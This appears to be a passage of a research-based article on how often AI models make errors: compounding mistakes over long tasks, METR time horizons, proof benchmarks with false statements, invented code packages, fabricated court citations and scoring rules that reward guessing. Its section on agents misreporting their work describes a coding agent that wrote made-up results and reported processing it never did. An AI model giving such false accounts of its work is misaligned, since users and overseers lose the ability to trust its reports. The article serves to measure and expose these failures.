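Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 25 and "chair" is −10, the total goes from 0 to 25 and then to 15. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

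All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, so accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

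Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a long context itself reduces accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 showed almost no such decline, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue an error-filled history with more errors.

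Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their further training rewards them for completing the task rather than continuing the text, or because the system deletes their working from earlier turns, so they work through each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns also helped the ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. Telling the ordinary models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

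Later work shows that errors in the context also affect reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 such models and tested them on eight tasks in math, science, code and puzzles. The failed attempts lowered accuracy and made similar mistakes more likely in new solutions. The effect was strongest in small open models, but it also appeared in the leading ones. Labeling the attempts as incorrect didn't prevent it. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, repeatedly revised its own work, its answers got worse.

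The two results are compatible because the tests differ. A reasoning model is unlikely to add the next number incorrectly just because a total from 50 turns ago was wrong. But if it is shown a flawed proof of the theorem it is trying to prove, it may follow the same argument without noticing the flaw. Both studies predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so the size of the effect in the current leading models is unknown.

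One remedy is to keep the context short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) has the model summarize its progress after each stretch of reasoning and continue from the summary alone. This removes old text that might mislead the model, but if the summary states a false result as established, the model no longer has the earlier steps that could reveal the mistake.

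### Error rates over a conversation

*HalluHard* measures error rates in three-reply conversations with follow-up questions. In law, research and medicine, where models had to cite sources, the share of claims that failed the check rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation.

The researchers attribute the rise to models conditioning on their earlier mistakes. The repeated references are weak evidence for this explanation. A follow-up question usually stays on the same topic, so citing the same source again is reasonable, and the researchers don't report how often *correct* references recur. Follow-up questions may also require finer details, which models are more likely to get wrong regardless of earlier mistakes. At least 80% of the incorrect references didn't recur, so direct copying probably accounts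 for only part of the increase.

An experiment like the one with running totals could settle the question. An evaluator would correct the errors in the first reply, ask the same follow-up question, and see whether the model made fewer mistakes.

In coding, the error rate fell in later turns. These conversations often began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A narrow request gives the model fewer chances to invent a package or function. The effect of a longer conversation on the error rate therefore depends on what the user asks for in later turns.

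A longer conversation is more likely to contain at least one error, even if the error rate falls with each turn. Suppose the chance that a model invents a function is 40% in the first reply, 30% in the second and 20% in the third. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the conversation is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 66%.

### Success rates and task length

Counting steps is difficult outside artificial tasks, because one agent may do in a single step what another does in five. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs each agent six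 times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time.

The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts success half of the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This is the *p*^*n* model with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

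Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate rise or fall with task length. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1, as Ord proposed, and falls as a task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the failure rate probably isn't constant. The table applies the formula to a two-hour horizon.

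| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | Human pattern (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton takes the falling rate to mean that agents get better as they work and overcome problems along the way. But METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same falling rate even if agents don't improve during a task.

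Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of steps on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. Its average success rate is 67% on 10-step tasks and 45% on 100-step tasks. If every step had the same failure rate, a 67% success rate on 10-step tasks would imply only 2% on 100-step tasks. The per-step failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

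Repeated runs suggest that such differences between tasks matter. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In METR's data for 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If task length alone set the chance of success and runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

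*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of modeling the task as a chain of steps. It finds that this explains the data about as well. But difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

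The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and that the data don't show which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred can't get a dependable task length from these data.

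### How long the horizons are now

Time horizons have grown quickly and become harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is wide partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

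In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

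The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

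Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exceed what companies see in their own work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of AI capability instead of measuring the models on METR's tasks, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. A large gap is still plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

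These rates also measure failure rather than confident error, since an agent that reports it couldn't finish fails the task without stating anything false.

### Why a failure rate needs a task length

Suppose a company announces that its agent fails 20% of its tasks. If each task has five steps, the *p*^*n* model implies an error rate of 4.4% per step. If each has 500 steps, the implied rate is about 0.04%, roughly a hundred times lower.

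The mix of task lengths in a test matters just as much. The typical agent in the table above, which has a two-hour horizon, would fail about a quarter of the tasks in a test with 90 fifteen-minute tasks and 10 eight-hour tasks. It would fail almost three-quarters if the test had 10 fifteen-minute tasks and 90 eight-hour tasks.

Even a stated number of steps can mislead, because steps differ in difficulty. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same range of Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues but had them keep a written counter that went up by one each turn. The models kept the counter correctly over lengths at which models failed to keep the running total. Adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding two digits, so 100 steps of counting are easier for a model than 100 steps of looking up and adding.

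## Why technical work makes fabrication visible

A long chain of technical steps can make a model's mistakes easier to catch, even though it gives the model more chances to make them. Most steps in a technical argument are exact, and later steps depend on earlier ones. An invented formula, physical constant or software function will therefore often conflict with something the reader can calculate, look up or run.

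Suppose someone asks how many squares of any size there are on an 8-by-8 chessboard, and a model replies:

1. A square with sides *k* cells long fits on the board in (9 − *k*)² positions.
2. The total is therefore 1² + 2² + … + 8².
3. By a standard identity, 1² + 2² + … + *n*² = *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6.
4. With *n* = 8, the total is 8 × 9 × 10 / 6 = 120.

The first two steps and the arithmetic in the last one are right, but the identity in step 3 is made up. It looks plausible because the formula on the right is correct for a different sum, 1 + 3 + 6 + 10 + …. A reader who doesn't know the real formula can still test this one by putting in a number. With *n* = 2, the left side is 1 + 4 = 5 and the right side is 2 × 3 × 4 / 6 = 4. The total also conflicts with step 1, which gives 64 squares of one cell, 49 with sides of two cells and 36 with sides of three. Those alone add up to 149, which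 is already more than the total in the last step. The correct total is 204.

An essay, by contrast, might say, "Chess has long reflected each society's ideas about order and power." Readers can't test this sentence by putting a number into it, and nothing later in the essay depends on its being true. Essays also contain exact claims, such as dates, but an essay with one wrong date usually still reads well, and a reader will find the mistake only by looking up that date. So the visibility of a fabrication depends more on the number of exact claims and the links between them than on the subject.

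An error that affects several claims is easier to notice, but only if someone checks them. Each affected claim is another chance to expose the error, just as each claim in a response is another chance to make one. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of exposing the error at each claim it affects, the reader notices 30% of errors that affect one claim and 83% of errors that affect five.

### Marking the answer and marking the proof

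The invented identity happens to hold for *n* = 1. If the question had been about a single-cell board, the model would have answered 1, and a grader who checked only the final answer would have marked it correct. A grader who read the whole argument would have found the false step, but that takes expertise and much more time.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark full proofs by 11 reasoning models for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts independently marked every attempt out of seven. Leading models of the time matched top human contestants in competitions that mark only a numerical answer, but on these proofs the best model scored 30% and seven of the 11 scored below 5%.

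One problem asks for all positive integers *k* that make a certain expression a whole number for every *n*. The answer is the even numbers, and a grader that checks only the final answer would accept it without a proof. The experts required one, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven.

Most of these failures were confident errors. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. The exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 said it couldn't produce a rigorous proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fabricated sources. In all four of its attempts at the last problem, it cited works that the graders couldn't find.

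MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics run by some of the same researchers, has since retired its contest benchmarks, including the 2026 olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) explains that models had become too good at them and might have seen some of the problems in training.

Researchers now also mark full proofs for research problems. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. They ran four AI systems on them, and 30 specialists refereed the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system wrote each one. At least one system produced a correct or nearly correct proof for seven of the ten problems. That figure is the share of problems solved by any of the four systems, not the share of solutions that were right. The problems were hard by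 design, since several leading models had failed all ten in preliminary tests.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered the routine parts in detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that don't contain the result. A proof can therefore contain many exact, checkable claims and still be vague where an error is most likely, so a reader who checks a few steps at random may well be reassured.

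### Proofs of false statements

Marking a proof is slow because the grader has to follow all of it. Some evaluators avoid this by choosing statements they know to be false and asking models to prove them. Any claimed proof must then contain an error, even if nobody has located it.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 501 problems from 2025 competitions so that the statement to be proved was false. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. GPT-5 did best of the 11 models and still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.1%.

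GPT-5's rate was 38.4% on problems that originally called for a proof, which implies about 11% on those that originally asked only for a final answer. The gap is partly because the proof problems were harder. When the researchers matched the two groups for difficulty, most models still did worse on proofs, although Grok 4 and both DeepSeek models did better. A test of final answers alone would have made GPT-5 look much more reliable than it was.

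The models were also more likely to accept a false statement if they couldn't solve the original problem. GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false versions of proof problems it could solve and 47.2% of the false versions of those it couldn't. This fits the chessboard example, since someone who can work out the right total will see the conflict with 120. But inability doesn't fully explain the errors, because Qwen3-4B, a small model, mostly argued for whichever side the user had chosen. It "proved" more than half of the false statements, but attempted to disprove them 97.7% of the time when the prompt asked for that.

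In MathArena's successor test, BrokenArXiv, models are asked to prove research claims, such as conjectures, that a recent paper has refuted. A response gets no points for claiming to prove the statement, one for proving a different statement without saying so, two for admitting that it changed the statement or couldn't prove it, and three for recognizing that the statement is false. A model that always said it couldn't prove the statement would score 66.7%. The table shows results from Dekoninck and colleagues, with two of MathArena's other tests for comparison.

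| Model | Final answers (October 2026) | False claims (October 2026) | Formal proofs (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon got slightly more final answers right than Opus 5.5 but scored 38 points lower on false claims. It averaged about 1.2 out of 3 on those claims, so at least 40% of its responses must have scored 1 or 0, meaning that it often presented a proof of something false or substituted a different statement.

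The best models have improved a great deal. In the August edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed to prove a false statement. In 77 it recognized that the statement was false, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't find a proof. It also labeled all 13 of its wrong answers on the final-answer test as guesses. Its true rate of bluffing may not be zero, because a model that bluffed 1% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of giving 168 responses without a bluff. But the rate is clearly far below GPT-5's on the older test.

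### Drafts and checked results

A mathematician can also have a computer check the proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. Its checker rejects any proof with a gap, so an invented lemma fails immediately. The last column of the table shows how often each model proved a recent research result in Lean.

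Opus 5.5 therefore failed on 52.8% of the statements, but this doesn't mean that someone who uses its accepted proofs should expect half of them to be wrong. The first figure describes the model's attempts and the second concerns what survives the check. If a share *e* of drafts is wrong and a check catches a share *c* of the wrong ones without rejecting any good ones, the share of errors among the results that pass is

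*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *e* *c*)

If half of a model's drafts are wrong and a check catches 98% of the wrong ones, about 2% of the accepted results are wrong. Without the check, the error rate is 50%.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an extreme case, tested AI systems on 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of up to $300 per problem. It accepted only formally verified solutions, which a computer checks line by line. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and 63 of the 68 problems remained open when the paper appeared in September.

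Checking also helps when the model gets another try. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 suspected errors in proofs of Euclid's propositions from three runs of Claude Opus. They confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the proof was right, and the AI judge had marked it wrong for omitting a case that the statement didn't require. All 26 faulty proofs became acceptable after another attempt, so an error count from the final versions would have been zero.

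Published results usually leave out failed drafts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and settled 13. Five of the solutions were apparently new, and the AI found the other eight in the literature. Dividing 13 by 700 gives neither a success rate for proofs nor an error rate for drafts.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation of a claim involving subtraction can produce a different theorem. In MathArena, a person compares each formal statement with the original claim, and a separate tool prevents the model from changing the formal statement.

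Human reviewers can also see errors that aren't there. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. One objection disappeared when the typeset source showed that PDF text extraction had dropped a bar over a symbol. The most serious remaining objection is from a specialist who wants a major revision of one chapter because some passages are too compressed. The first objection was easy to settle because it depended on a single symbol, but a compressed passage gives a reviewer less to test.

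### Invented packages, functions and arguments

Programmers build most software from packages, which are collections of code other people have written. To use a package, they need the exact names of the package and its functions, and the arguments (inputs) each function accepts. A model can invent any of these. The examples in the table come from *HalluHard* and use Python.

| Invention | Example | What happens |
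|---|---|---|
| A package version | `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1` | The installer can't find it |
| Something inside a real package | `from numpy import dataframe` | The program stops at the import |
| A function | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | The program stops when it reaches the call |
| An argument to a real function | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The program stops when it reaches the call |

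When code fails because a language model invented a function or library, the error message names the missing item, so a programmer needs no special knowledge to see that something is wrong. A historian who reads about an invented treaty gets no such message.

Running the code doesn't catch every fabrication. Python looks up a function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so a program that calls an invented function only when a payment fails will work until the first failed payment. Compilers for languages such as Java catch this mistake before the program starts. JavaScript ignores extra arguments, so an invented one may do nothing and cause no error. An attacker can also publish harmful code under a package name that models tend to invent, so the installation succeeds instead of producing an error.

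A program may also give the wrong result even though nothing in it is invented. The user will notice only by comparing the result with one obtained independently, which is why programmers write tests with known answers.

The HalluHard coding rates given earlier, 16% to 41% for five setups from 2025, apply to responses as written. An agent that runs its own code can fix many invented names before the user sees the result, so such rates are likely to overstate the fabrication left in its finished work.

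### When an agent misreports its work

A coding agent usually ends with a message about what it did. It might say that it read all the files, changed two functions and ran the tests without a failure. These claims are exact enough to check against a log of the agent's commands, but a user who reads only the message can't check them. An invented test result is harder to notice than an invented function because it doesn't make the program crash or change it in any other way.

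In a Google developer forum post, *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad*, a user complained about an agent that had reported processing 13,249 items from an archive of map images in 4.13 seconds. According to the breakdown in the post, the agent had written made-up results in a loop. The reported time was a clue that the work hadn't happened. The archive's files averaged about 5 megabytes, so if each item was one file, the agent would have had to read about 17 gigabytes a second, which is far beyond most disks. Other figures in the agent's report, such as the number of files in the archive, were real.

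One complaint can't establish how often agents give false accounts of their work. A hallucination rate may not include these accounts, since OpenAI counts them as deception in its GPT-5.2 system card. An evaluator who has the log can measure how often they occur by comparing each claim in the agent's final message with the commands it ran.

### Invented court cases

Legal citations are just as exact, though law isn't a technical field in the same sense. A citation gives the parties, the volume, the page, the court and the year, and anyone with access to a legal database can look it up. The opposing party also has a strong reason to do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

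Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. In one Canadian case, the tribunal found that the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" doesn't exist. The database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It had 712 eleven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

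The quarterly number of cases has been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. That may be right, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, about a third more than the 712 in the database at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently added many older cases since then and may well add more from this autumn.

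The database counts decisions, so it doesn't give an error rate. According to its own description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it leaves out fake citations that no court has dealt with. It also has no denominator, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. To get a rate, an evaluator has to test the tools. Magesh (2025) reported in *Hallucination‐Free* that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although those tools are now old.

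A citation lookup shows whether a case exists, but as Hicks points out, someone has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted to using AI and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A reader can check a quotation by searching the judgment for the exact words. Without quotation marks, the same sentence becomes a paraphrase, and refuting it takes an argument about what the judgment means.

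AI can help with checking, and it too does best on exact claims. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs for *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases caught all the nonexistent citations and 97% of the wrong case names, but only 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real case. These figures don't show how often the agent flagged sound citations.

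Human citation errors make the citations that models invent harder to count. Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid case citations. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports that about 6% were defective in every year, with no spike after chatbots arrived. Part of the reason is that a lawyer's wrong page number looks much like a model's. The number of invented cases could also have risen sharply and still be too small to noticeably change a total that already includes so many ordinary mistakes.

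### Do technical fields only look worse?

Since technical work exposes errors, a count of known errors may make mathematics, software and law look worse than fields where people rarely check. This can make equal error rates look different, as in the earlier comparison of programs with local history summaries, and can even reverse a ranking. If a model errs in 10% of its programs and 20% of its management essays, and users notice 90% of the faulty programs but 20% of the faulty essays, the reported rates will be 9% for programs and 4% for essays.

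Errors can also go unnoticed where checking is easy. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Anyone could have looked them up, but preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction. Unlike a litigant, a peer reviewer gains nothing from finding a fake reference, and no program crashes because of one. Incentives to check seem to matter about as much as exactness in making fabrication visible.

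Checkable work may also have lower true error rates, because developers can automatically reward a model for answers that pass a check. No program can mark an essay on management as reliably. Dekoninck and colleagues turned past papers into almost 6,000 questions with checkable solutions and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a larger model's answers. Its accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points on research questions with a final answer and by 10.6 points on telling true statements from false ones. The experiment supports the idea but doesn't show how large the effect is across fields, because it covers one small model and has no comparison with a field that lacks such questions.

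Such training improves only what the check measures. The models tested on the 2025 olympiad had been trained with rewards for final answers, and Petrov and colleagues saw signs of this in the models' proofs. The models often tested a pattern on a few small numbers and declared it true in general, which is a good way to find an answer but doesn't prove it. One model, QwQ, worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of the problem about *k*, but it gave only 2 as its answer because its training had taught it to put a single final answer in a box.

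## How scoring rules reward or discourage guessing

Most benchmarks encourage guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so answering is the better policy whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will gain about 10 points and state about 3,640 false dates, yet it will rank above a model that always declines, which will score zero.

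### The penalty for a chosen threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, while a correct one still earns one point and declining earns zero. The expected score from answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, the evaluator sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

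*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score from answering | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3.0 | Decline |

The penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply as the confidence threshold for answering approaches 100%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 100 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

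An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving one point for a correct answer, *t* points for declining and zero for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, answering has an expected score of 0.6 for the model that is 60% confident, while declining scores 0.75. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand.

Even a tiny penalty can change a ranking. The SimpleQA results from the first section illustrate this: o4-mini got 75% of questions wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong. Their scores per 100 questions would be:

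| Penalty | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points. If the penalty is 1 point or more, both models score lower than a model that declines every question.

### Stating the rule in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an open rubric, meaning that the question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. If a wrong answer loses one point, the prompt would state this and instruct the model to abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the grader measures ordinary accuracy, the prompt would instruct the model to make its best guess. A closed rubric leaves the scoring rule unstated, so the model has to behave the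 same way whatever the penalty.

The second proposal is to add open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, instead of creating more hallucination tests. OpenAI argues that a good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of other evaluations reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its marking scale could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

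Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also reports calibration error, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answers every question wrongly and gives its confidence as 0% is perfectly calibrated.

An open rubric can show whether a model declines because it lacks the answer or because it is cautious by default. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in the usual way, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini went from attempting 37% of the questions to attempting nearly all of them, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of the extra attempts were right, compared with 43% of the questions it had first chosen to answer, so it had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong.

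### Would developers adopt a method that reduces errors?

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring rules affect which methods look worth adopting. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four models and tried a consistency check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

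| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

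The check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would drop it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score.

The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks because it came from a different procedure. Declining to answer has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The result shows that a second attempt helps a little with guessing, but not that the original check stops hurting accuracy.

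The penalty columns are more convincing. They show that mentioning the penalty in the prompt helps even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned it.

### Do models adjust to the stakes?

In that experiment, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But they still didn't decline nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so declining everything would have scored higher.

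Trials by other researchers are less encouraging. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models rarely declined to answer even when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, and their scores fell sharply as a result. When the researchers discarded answers in which the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty, scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved. The models' stated confidence was therefore informative, but they weren't using it to decide whether to answer.

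*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews other trials with mixed results. In one, leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for wrong answers grew but still didn't maximize their expected score. They made better decisions when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. This suggests that combining the steps is part of the difficulty.

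The wording of the incentive may matter too. *I-CALM* (2026) stated the scoring rule in the prompt and encouraged models to be truthful and humble. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that its models responded far more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for errors. A model that maximized its expected score would show some of this difference. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining earns nothing, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Raising the penalty by half a point moves that threshold to 60%, while adding half a point for declining moves it to 75%.

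### AA-Omniscience's net score

Jackson and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point for AA-Omniscience, so its net score rewards answering only above 50% confidence. The test is only partly open-rubric, because they tell models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A model that is 60% sure might reasonably decline, although answering would gain it 0.2 points on average.

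A model that declined every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have placed it behind only three of the 36 models at launch and ahead of GPT-5, which answered 39% of the questions correctly. They reply that such behavior is rare in practice. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

If a scoring rule adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining, a model that always declines scores zero. That score is reasonable if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, because a model with more wrong answers than right ones is then worse than no model. But the net score shouldn't be read as a measure of knowledge, since a model with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones also scores zero. Publishing accuracy beside the net score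 is enough to distinguish that model from one that always declines.

### When one error voids the whole task

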